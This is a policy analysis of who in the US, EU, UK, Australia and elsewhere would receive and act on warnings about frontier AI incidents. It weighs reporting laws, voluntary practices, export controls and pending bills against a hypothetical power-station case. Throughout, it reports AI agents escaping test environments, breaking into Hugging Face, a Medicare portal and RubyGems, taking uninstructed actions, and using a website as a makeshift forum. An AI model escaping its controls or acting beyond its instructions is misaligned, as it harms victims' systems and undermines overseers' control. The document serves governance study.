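Taken literally, this statement requires the managers to tell the federal government at once, but a White House task force cannot normally create a legal duty by announcing one. That takes an act of Congress, or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorised to make it. The task force also warned of consequences for companies that kept quiet but did not specify them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying a Bloomberg report.

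The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a White House account that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton said in a television interview that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". But according to MeriTalk (2026), the task force was then still considering mandatory reporting. It seems fair to read Clayton's remark as a political demand rather than a description of the law.

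The demand could still be effective. AI companies want federal contracts and permission to sell their models abroad, and the task force's leaders warned them that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Managers who had read this would probably report an event. Such pressure works less well when a company is unsure whether an event is serious enough to report, because it has no rule to check the event against.

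The task force asked Michael to design a process through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other incidents. On 4 November he also promised to publish all the laws that already apply to American AI companies "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He wanted to build public confidence in the companies, and feared that otherwise "535 legislators" would write a law that could kill the industry. The task force's recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027.

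### The voluntary practices of 16 October

A day after the task force's first meeting, three federal agencies published ten recommended practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. The agencies were the NSA; NIST, the federal standards agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

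According to the National Law Review (2026), the document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system.

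The model's hour on the internet would almost certainly qualify. The managers would not have to show injury, deception or catastrophic risk, so this definition suits early warnings much better than the one in the state laws. But the model's ability to attack power stations would not qualify by itself, because the definition covers only actions. It would therefore exclude an equally dangerous model that stayed within its limits.

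The word "uninstructed" could also cause trouble. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker told the agent to take it, for example through commands hidden in a web page. The distinction is useful because an attack calls for better protection against attackers, while an uninstructed action calls for a better-behaved model. But the managers may need days to work out which occurred, and they would do better to report the event first.

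Under the voluntary practices, they should preserve the model's weights and logs, pause similar agents and have people verify the key facts. They should resume the work only after checking that stronger controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it. They should also notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and make any legally required reports. The agencies then invite them to share details with a testing centre at NIST and a new Super Intelligence Security Center at the NSA.

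According to the National Law Review, the practices are likely to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. A developer that ignored them could then find it hard to defend itself in court after an accident. This gives developers some incentive to follow the practices, but in the power-station case no accident has happened yet and there is nobody to sue.

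### Who could examine the model?

The testing centre at NIST, part of the Commerce Department, is the most obvious place to send a report. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research.

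Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worry that political appointees could tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. For the managers, the more immediate problem is that the centre can study their model only if they cooperate.

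The NSA has the most formal role in judging how dangerous a model is, but only for hacking. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

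This process measures only cyber abilities, so it would suit the power-station model but not a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. The managers could also decline to take part.

CISA's position is less clear. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA had no visible part in the new task force, although it helped write the October practices. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but not to AI companies. It also helps run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. Gold Eagle checks reports of these flaws, removes duplicates and helps get the flaws fixed, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

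This would be very useful to the power stations, because Gold Eagle could pass the flaws to the software's makers. But Gold Eagle deals only with flaws in other people's software. It would not examine why the model got online or decide whether its developer should continue the tests. The managers could therefore report the flaws, see them fixed, and reasonably feel that they had dealt with the warning, even though its most dangerous part had stayed inside the company.

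### The order against Anthropic in June

The Commerce Department has recently shown that it can stop people from using a model. On 12 June it told Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national anywhere in the world. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department's letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for all its customers.

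Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5* says the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but it did not use export controls.

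So the Commerce Department could probably keep the power-station model off the market before anyone was hurt, without having to prove that the model had deceived anybody. This is the strongest evidence that someone in Washington has some power over frontier AI.

However, export controls govern who may access a technology, and the escape happened inside the company. A ban on sharing the model with foreigners would not obviously let the department make the developer repair its test environment, and American engineers could keep running the same tests. A licence rule also does not require the developer to tell the department what it has found, and the department cannot restrict a model it does not know about.

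The power to restrict a model and the job of assessing it also belong to different parts of the department. When members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was done elsewhere in the department and cited CAISI, according to S&P Global. He would not confirm or deny a report that the head of Amazon had raised concerns with the White House before the order. This division is sensible if CAISI is strong, but in 2026 it had a tiny budget and no permanent director.

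The FTC can demand documents from companies and take action against unfair or deceptive business practices. If the developer had publicly claimed that its unreleased models could not reach the internet, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive. Otherwise it would have to argue that the developer's conduct was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, which is difficult when the model has no customers. The developer has no general duty to tell the FTC about a dangerous model, so an investigation would probably begin only after the news came out some other way.

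### Two accounts of an offer of leniency

Managers may also keep quiet because a report could be used against them. The task force addressed this problem on 12 November, but news organisations disagree about whom it wanted to protect. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, says the task force recommended limiting liability for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents.

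A Reuters report carried by CNA describes a narrower proposal. Citing the administration's statement, it says the task force discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, likewise writes that the relief was for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and quotes the task force's concern for organisations that until recently had "reasonable protections in place".

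The narrower version is more likely to be right, because Reuters and Geller both draw on the administration's own words, while Bloomberg relied on an unnamed official. Under that version, the relief would have covered Hugging Face but probably not OpenAI, and it would not protect the managers in the power-station case. In all of these accounts, the task force only encouraged other agencies to be lenient.

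### What changed in December

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages and payments secure. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

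This is fairly encouraging, because it resembles half of the power-station case. Companies found a worrying ability before it had caused any known harm, and reported it to agencies that could judge it. But the statement does not identify the affected systems. The Paypers does not say when the companies made their discoveries or first contacted the government, so outsiders cannot tell how long the warning took to arrive. A company might also be more willing to report an impressive discovery than an embarrassing escape.

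The next day, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord on AI in September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported at the time that the vice president favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies had promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. They have now agreed to some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

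- By 31 December 2026, they are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for making sure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls. They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance.

If the companies keep these promises, managers will find it harder to suppress a warning, because an auditor and some directors may ask about it. None of the listed steps requires anyone to tell the government. The accord is also voluntary, and the Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

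### The test of ownership

The president can call in the heads of the NSA and the Commerce Department, ask one of them to take charge and settle any dispute between them, so one could argue that he already owns such a warning. But these powers help only after somebody has decided that the matter is important enough to take to him. Luxembourg's Prime Minister was in a similar position in July 2021, and the crisis unit still did not meet until hours after the red alert.

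The White House also announced plans in late November to move its cyber teams under two security councils and include the Office of the National Cyber Director in the new arrangement, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. This might make the chain of command clearer, but until the reorganization is finished, officials may have to check who handles a report from an AI company.

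The table rates each body against the five conditions of ownership in the power-station case as it stood in early December 2026. The ratings are rough judgments and concern this case only, so a body with strong powers elsewhere can still score badly.

| Body | Can draw information from others | Can assign tasks | Follows them up | Can raise obstacles | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
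| California's Office of Emergency Services | Partly, through required reports and summaries | No | No | Partly, within the state | No |
| New York's new office, from January 2027 | Partly, through required reports | No | No | Partly, within the state | No |
| CAISSI | Only if the developer cooperates | No | No | Yes, informally | No |
| NSA | Only if the developer cooperates | No | No | Yes | Partly, for judging cyber abilities |
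| CISA | Partly, about software flaws | Only to civilian federal agencies | Partly | Yes | Partly, for protecting networks |
| Commerce Department's export bureau | Partly, through CAISSI | Partly, by restricting access | Yes, for its own restrictions | Yes | Partly, for exports |
| FTC | Yes, once it investigates | Partly, if the developer broke consumer law | Yes, for its own orders | Partly, through the courts | Partly, for protecting consumers |
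| Super Intelligence Force | By political pressure | By request | Partly | Yes, to the president | Unclear |

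## Who would act outside the United States, or when a warning crosses borders?

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to one named office. Britain has a government institute that tests such models but cannot stop one. The Australian government learned from an email that an AI model had broken into its Medicare statistics portal. The developer, the computers and the victim in a single incident may also all be in different countries.

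### The European duty to report

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that a failure could do large-scale harm. Article 55 requires their developers to assess and reduce these risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has published a reporting template. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

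The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" is. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets these deadlines for a first report:

- two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
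- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Each deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. In the Medicare case, the deadlines would have started running on 11 August, 54 days after the intrusion, so they do little about slow detection.

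Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta has not signed. It still has the legal duty, but it has not promised to meet the deadlines.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission could not enforce the duty to report until 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how the AI Office can now increase the pressure on a developer:

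1. It can demand documents and other information, and set a deadline.
2. If the answers are not good enough, it can test the model itself. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give access and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help.
3. It can require the developer to fix a problem. In serious cases it can restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
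4. The Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in sales, the limit would be €300 million.

The Office can also hear from people other than developers. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in the industry, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. The OpenAI employees who reportedly complained about the monitoring of tests could have used such a channel after their company ignored them. A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Office to systemic risks. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control.

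### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, this must mean before its own announcement on 21 July. It therefore seems to have told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack within about a day of realising that its agents were probably responsible, whereas it took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

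The European duty may explain part of this difference, since OpenAI knew which office to tell and had signed a code with a five-day deadline. But the Hugging Face attack was already in the news, so OpenAI would have had good reason to hurry anyway.

In October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report without having independently verified it.

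The Commission has confirmed part of this account. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in a speech on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the recipients. Five days earlier, she had said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models and covered whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

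Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found that either company broke the law, so the word "investigation" may overstate how far the matter had gone.

### Was the attack a "serious incident"?

It is disputed whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Fischer and Presta note that the attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

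Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view, that the Hugging Face attack is reportable, but worries that future incidents may not be. He is a member of the Commission's expert panel, so he knows the subject well but is not a complete outsider.

The other dispute is over whether the Act covers testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Arnold and Llerena report that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and that one of the two models behind them was unreleased. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that the current rules do not apply to testing.

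The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers' duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (The New Indian Express), a spokesman said the Commission could enforce the law during testing if a developer lost control of a model and this affected the EU's internal market.

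The Commission has a reasonable argument, because a model that breaks into a real company is no longer acting only inside a test. But legislators who wrote about "real-world conditions" probably had planned trials in mind. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is written as a product law, with duties that depend on whether somebody has put a product on the market. Only a court can settle this, and a developer that expects to win may be slow to cooperate.

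Even the Commission's reading would probably exclude the power-station case. The model spent an hour on the internet and hurt nobody, so there would be no serious incident for the managers to report and no effect on the European market. The managers would still have a duty to assess and reduce the risk. The Office could ask them about it, but would first need a reason to.

### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

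In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. If so, the company may be within its rights, but the Office will hear mainly about the incidents that are hardest to hide.

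### Staff and political support

The Office may have too few experts to use its powers well. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The Commission announced 38 additional posts in July, but in October AFP counted only about 125 people in total. Benifei wants the Office to have more technical staff, more independence and stronger political backing.

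The Office also depends on decisions made in Washington. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following the American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. An American agency that restricts a dangerous model may therefore delay the European experts who could help assess it.

Using the strongest powers could be politically risky. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The regulators before 2008 also had powers they did not use, even though they faced much less pressure from a foreign government.

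Restricting a model in Europe might not be the right remedy for an accident in a laboratory. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had shut down the model and was using another. He wants regulators to spell out what they could require, such as keeping models off the internet until the developer has fixed the problem.

### Britain's testers

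The UK AI Security Institute has some of the best technical knowledge of any government body, and Arnold and Llerena recommend it as a source of expertise for American policymakers. But the institute has no legal power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model, and it usually relies on developers' consent to test unreleased models.

The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which would normally receive its warnings. If the danger involved hacking, the National Cyber Security Centre could advise possible victims. Neither body has a law designed to make a frontier developer halt a test, so ministers would mostly have to persuade the company or ask its home government for help. Britain's lead departments faced a similar problem before the pandemic, but here the department needs the cooperation of people in another country.

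In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's update on AI a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier models.

### Australia after the Medicare case

The Australian government first responded by making the intrusion public and criticising OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable". As well as setting up the task force on notification, OpenAI promised that its chief strategy officer would appear before the Australian Parliament, as Smalley and Greig reported.

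These steps could produce a good account of one incident and a better contact list. But OpenAI proposed the task force, and a company's promise to cooperate is weaker than a legal duty to report.

A contact list would also need more than one entry. The New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health, whose websites the agents reached, are state agencies, while Medicare is federal. A developer that told only the federal government would be relying on it to warn the states.

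Australia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks on their own systems, but this requirement does not help when the operator has not noticed the attack. In that case, only the developer can give the warning, and the developer may be based in California.

### Three countries and one incident

Suppose a developer in California tests a model on rented computers in Malaysia, and the model breaks into a hospital in Brazil. The hospital notices an intruder but cannot tell where it came from. The Malaysian data centre's operator sees a customer using a lot of computing power. The developer's logs contain the explanation, but nobody has read them yet.

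Brazilian officials can protect the hospital, but they cannot easily make a Californian company hand over its logs. American officials could press the developer but may not know that anything has happened in Brazil. Malaysian officials could ask the data centre for records if somebody told them which customer to ask about. Each government could reasonably think that another should take the lead. The European AI Office could ask questions if the developer sold its models in the EU, but the Commission's argument about effects on the European market would be weak.

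The EU Act partly addresses this. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have an agreement that protects it. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use this provision, because the AI Office may receive reports that American agencies do not.

But the article permits sharing without requiring it, and each agreement takes time to negotiate. The other country also needs a regulator to receive the information. Britain's institute and its American counterpart, the testing centre at NIST, do not regulate the models they test, so neither clearly qualifies. A government that waits until an emergency to work this out will probably be too late.

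Government institutes that study AI have also had an international network since November 2024. Its first members included the United States, the EU, Britain, Australia and Japan, but not China. They compare methods and have run some tests together. The network helps experts in different countries know whom to call, which might have kept OpenAI's notice from going to a general inbox. But it cannot require a developer to hand over records or a member government to act.

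### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported the agreement. In its statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

The channel could be very valuable if an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, because a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. But each government would have to believe the other, and might fear revealing how capable its models are or how badly a developer had controlled them.

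The US government can also pass on only what it knows. If an American developer takes two months to discover an intrusion and has no clear legal duty to report it, the government will have nothing to send through the channel while Chinese investigators draw their own conclusions.

### Who passes the test

The table applies the five conditions of ownership to these bodies. As before, the ratings are rough judgments.

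| Body | Can draw information from others | Can assign tasks | Follows them up | Can raise obstacles | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, from developers | Yes, to developers | Yes, if it has the staff | Yes, within the Commission | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly if developers cooperate | No | Partly, by testing again | Yes, to ministers | Only for its research |
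| UK science and technology department | Partly, through the institute | By request | Partly | Yes | Partly, to Parliament |
| Australian federal government | Yes, from its own agencies | Yes, to its own agencies | Partly | Yes | Yes, for its own systems |
| Network of AI institutes | If members agree | No | No | Partly, through members | No |
| US–China channel | If both governments agree | No | Unclear | Yes | No |

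The AI Office passes when a model on the European market causes a serious incident in Europe. If the model is still in testing, the Office passes only if the Commission's disputed reading of the law is right. The Australian government can take responsibility for repairing a Medicare portal, but it cannot make an American developer change how it runs its tests. None of these bodies passes in the Brazilian hospital case.

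## Which proposals would give such a warning an owner, and would they work?

Researchers, a former official and members of Congress have proposed ways to make somebody in the American government responsible for warnings about frontier AI. Most would create a good place to send a warning. Fewer would let the recipient make a developer change anything, and some of the strongest would apply only after a model's release. The invented power-station case is therefore a useful check on these proposals, because it involves an unreleased model with a dangerous ability that escaped from a test but hurt nobody.

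The Frontier Model Forum (2026) points out that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them are different tools that people often confuse. An owner in the sense used here needs all three.

### A place to send reports

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Congress create a voluntary reporting hub at NIST. Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public could send it confidential reports of harm and of situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous capabilities. The hub could accept both parts of the power-station warning, the model's ability and its escape.

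The proposed NIST hub is modeled on the confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration as a neutral third party. Like NASA, NIST does not punish companies, so they might speak to it more frankly. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Its staff could follow up credible threats and tell the leaders of the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments, among others, but none of them would have to act.

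A hub also needs reports of events that caused no harm. Most official definitions of an AI incident require actual harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Hoefer cites a recent paper from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, that recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and encouraging companies to report early and candidly. This is sensible because whether an event causes harm often depends on luck, as it did with the false murder tip in Philadelphia.

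### An agency that could order changes

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a much stronger arrangement, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It would work in four steps:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that it cannot help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws.
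2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. The developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. The agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary, and gets enough access to the model and its records to investigate the cause.
4. The agency can require all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures, including those that have not had an incident.

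The definition of an incident is the best part of this proposal. It doesn't require harm or proof that the model deceived anyone, so a worrying test result could be enough. A developer could still avoid reports by making claims too vague to contradict, so someone in government would have to check the cases.

The regime would apply only after a developer released a model to the public, so it would not cover the power-station case or most of the incidents of 2026. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write such cases for internal use. That extension looks essential after the attack on Hugging Face.

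### A weekly council

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), by the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the main developers would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official. That official would be accountable for deciding what to do next, and could order more government testing, call an emergency response or go to the president.

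Of all the proposals, this one most clearly names the person who must answer for the result. It needs no new law, so a president could start it within weeks. But without a law, a developer could refuse to hand over a model that the official had ordered the NSA to test. The next president could also abolish the council, much as the White House pandemic office lost nearly all its staff.

Developers might also hesitate to describe an embarrassing near miss in front of their competitors. The former CISA head replies that a similar group at the agency got fierce competitors to cooperate on security. That experience is relevant, but the account comes from the person who ran the agency.

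### Four bills in Congress

None of the four main bills had become law by the end of November 2026. They would give the warning to different parts of the government:

| Bill | Who receives the warning | When | Strongest power | Power-station case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | Within 7 days | Telling leaders of Congress | Probably covered |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | New under secretary in Commerce | Within 72 hours | Suspending work on a model | Covered if the escape was a "loss of control" |
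| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Within 15 days | Shutting down a system | Not covered |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release | Making release depend on changes | Covered only once release is near |

The AI Incident Reporting Act fits the case best as a warning system. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have to report models that try to evade human oversight, as well as capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The description of the bill mentions no power to make a developer stop.

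The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give Commerce that power. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas the state laws count it only if somebody is hurt. But it does not define "loss of control", and the developer's lawyer might argue that an hour online was too brief to qualify.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, a private organisation with access to their unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed.

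Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill may already allow some earlier action, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and the danger from the power-station model is arguably present even if no attack is near. But a court might well read the phrase more narrowly.

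Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has since been revising it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but no new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

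The AI Kill Switch Act sounds stronger, because Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that covered incidents include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But Broadband Breakfast found that the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the company must offer the system to others. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the power-station case would meet neither condition.

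Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before that admission, so they probably did not write the exclusion with Hugging Face in mind. Some exclusion makes sense, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and Homeland Security doesn't need a report every time they succeed. The exclusion could end when a model reaches a computer outside the test.

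The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review powerful models before release, under rules written by Commerce. According to MeriTalk, the review could take 30 days, plus a 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. The review would catch the power-station model before customers could use it, but the company might have been running it internally for months by then.

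If Congress passed all four bills unchanged, a developer might have to report one event to Commerce under two different deadlines and to Homeland Security under a third, then show the same model to the NSA. The bills also sit with different committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split up an earlier draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Splitting it made each part easier to pass, but it also makes it more likely that a warning will have several partial owners.

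### How the proposals do on the test

These rough ratings apply to the cases each proposal covers. They assume that Congress or the president adopts the proposal as written and provides enough money.

| Proposal | Can draw information from others | Can assign tasks | Follows them up | Can raise obstacles | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting hub | Only what people send | No | Partly | Yes, to departments | No |
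| Ortega's agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Weekly council | If companies agree | To agencies only | Yes, weekly | Yes, to the president | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, through reports | No | Partly | Yes, to Congress | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Partly, mainly in emergencies | Yes, through verifiers | Yes, to the Secretary | Partly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after an incident | Yes, after an incident | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
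| American AI Security Act | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Ortega's agency and the FRONTIER Act come closest to giving such a warning an owner. Ortega's agency has the advantage that it could give binding instructions before an emergency, as Britain's Financial Policy Committee can. A workable combination might use the FRONTIER Act's office and verifiers, Ortega's definition of an incident, and his agency's power to order ordinary repairs, and apply them all to unreleased models.

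### Would companies still speak frankly?

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to a safety researcher. Companies may therefore let lawyers remove the most informative parts, or decide that an event does not quite meet the definition of an incident.

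Suppose a developer expects that reporting an incident honestly would cost it $20 million in lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for not reporting is up to $1 million a day, so if the government discovers the incident 100 days after the deadline, the penalty could reach $100 million. On these figures alone, reporting saves the developer money only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, that threshold would fall to 5 per cent. The real thresholds are probably lower, because concealing an incident would bring lawsuits of its own.

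*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, when they disclose near misses. European aviation rules, described in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), offer a precedent. They combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and avoid punishing the person who reports.

This answer is good for near misses but weaker when somebody has been hurt. A victim should not lose a case because the company reported the accident first. Congress could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself while leaving them free to demand the logs and question the engineers. The FRONTIER Act's protections are less complete. According to PolicyRisk, it would exempt the verifiers' assessments from freedom-of-information requests. But state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports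 and could sue over violations of the reporting rules.

Employees also need protection. The bill's confidential channel would accept reports from the public, but protection for AI whistleblowers is in a separate bill that no committee had taken up for amendment and a vote by late November.

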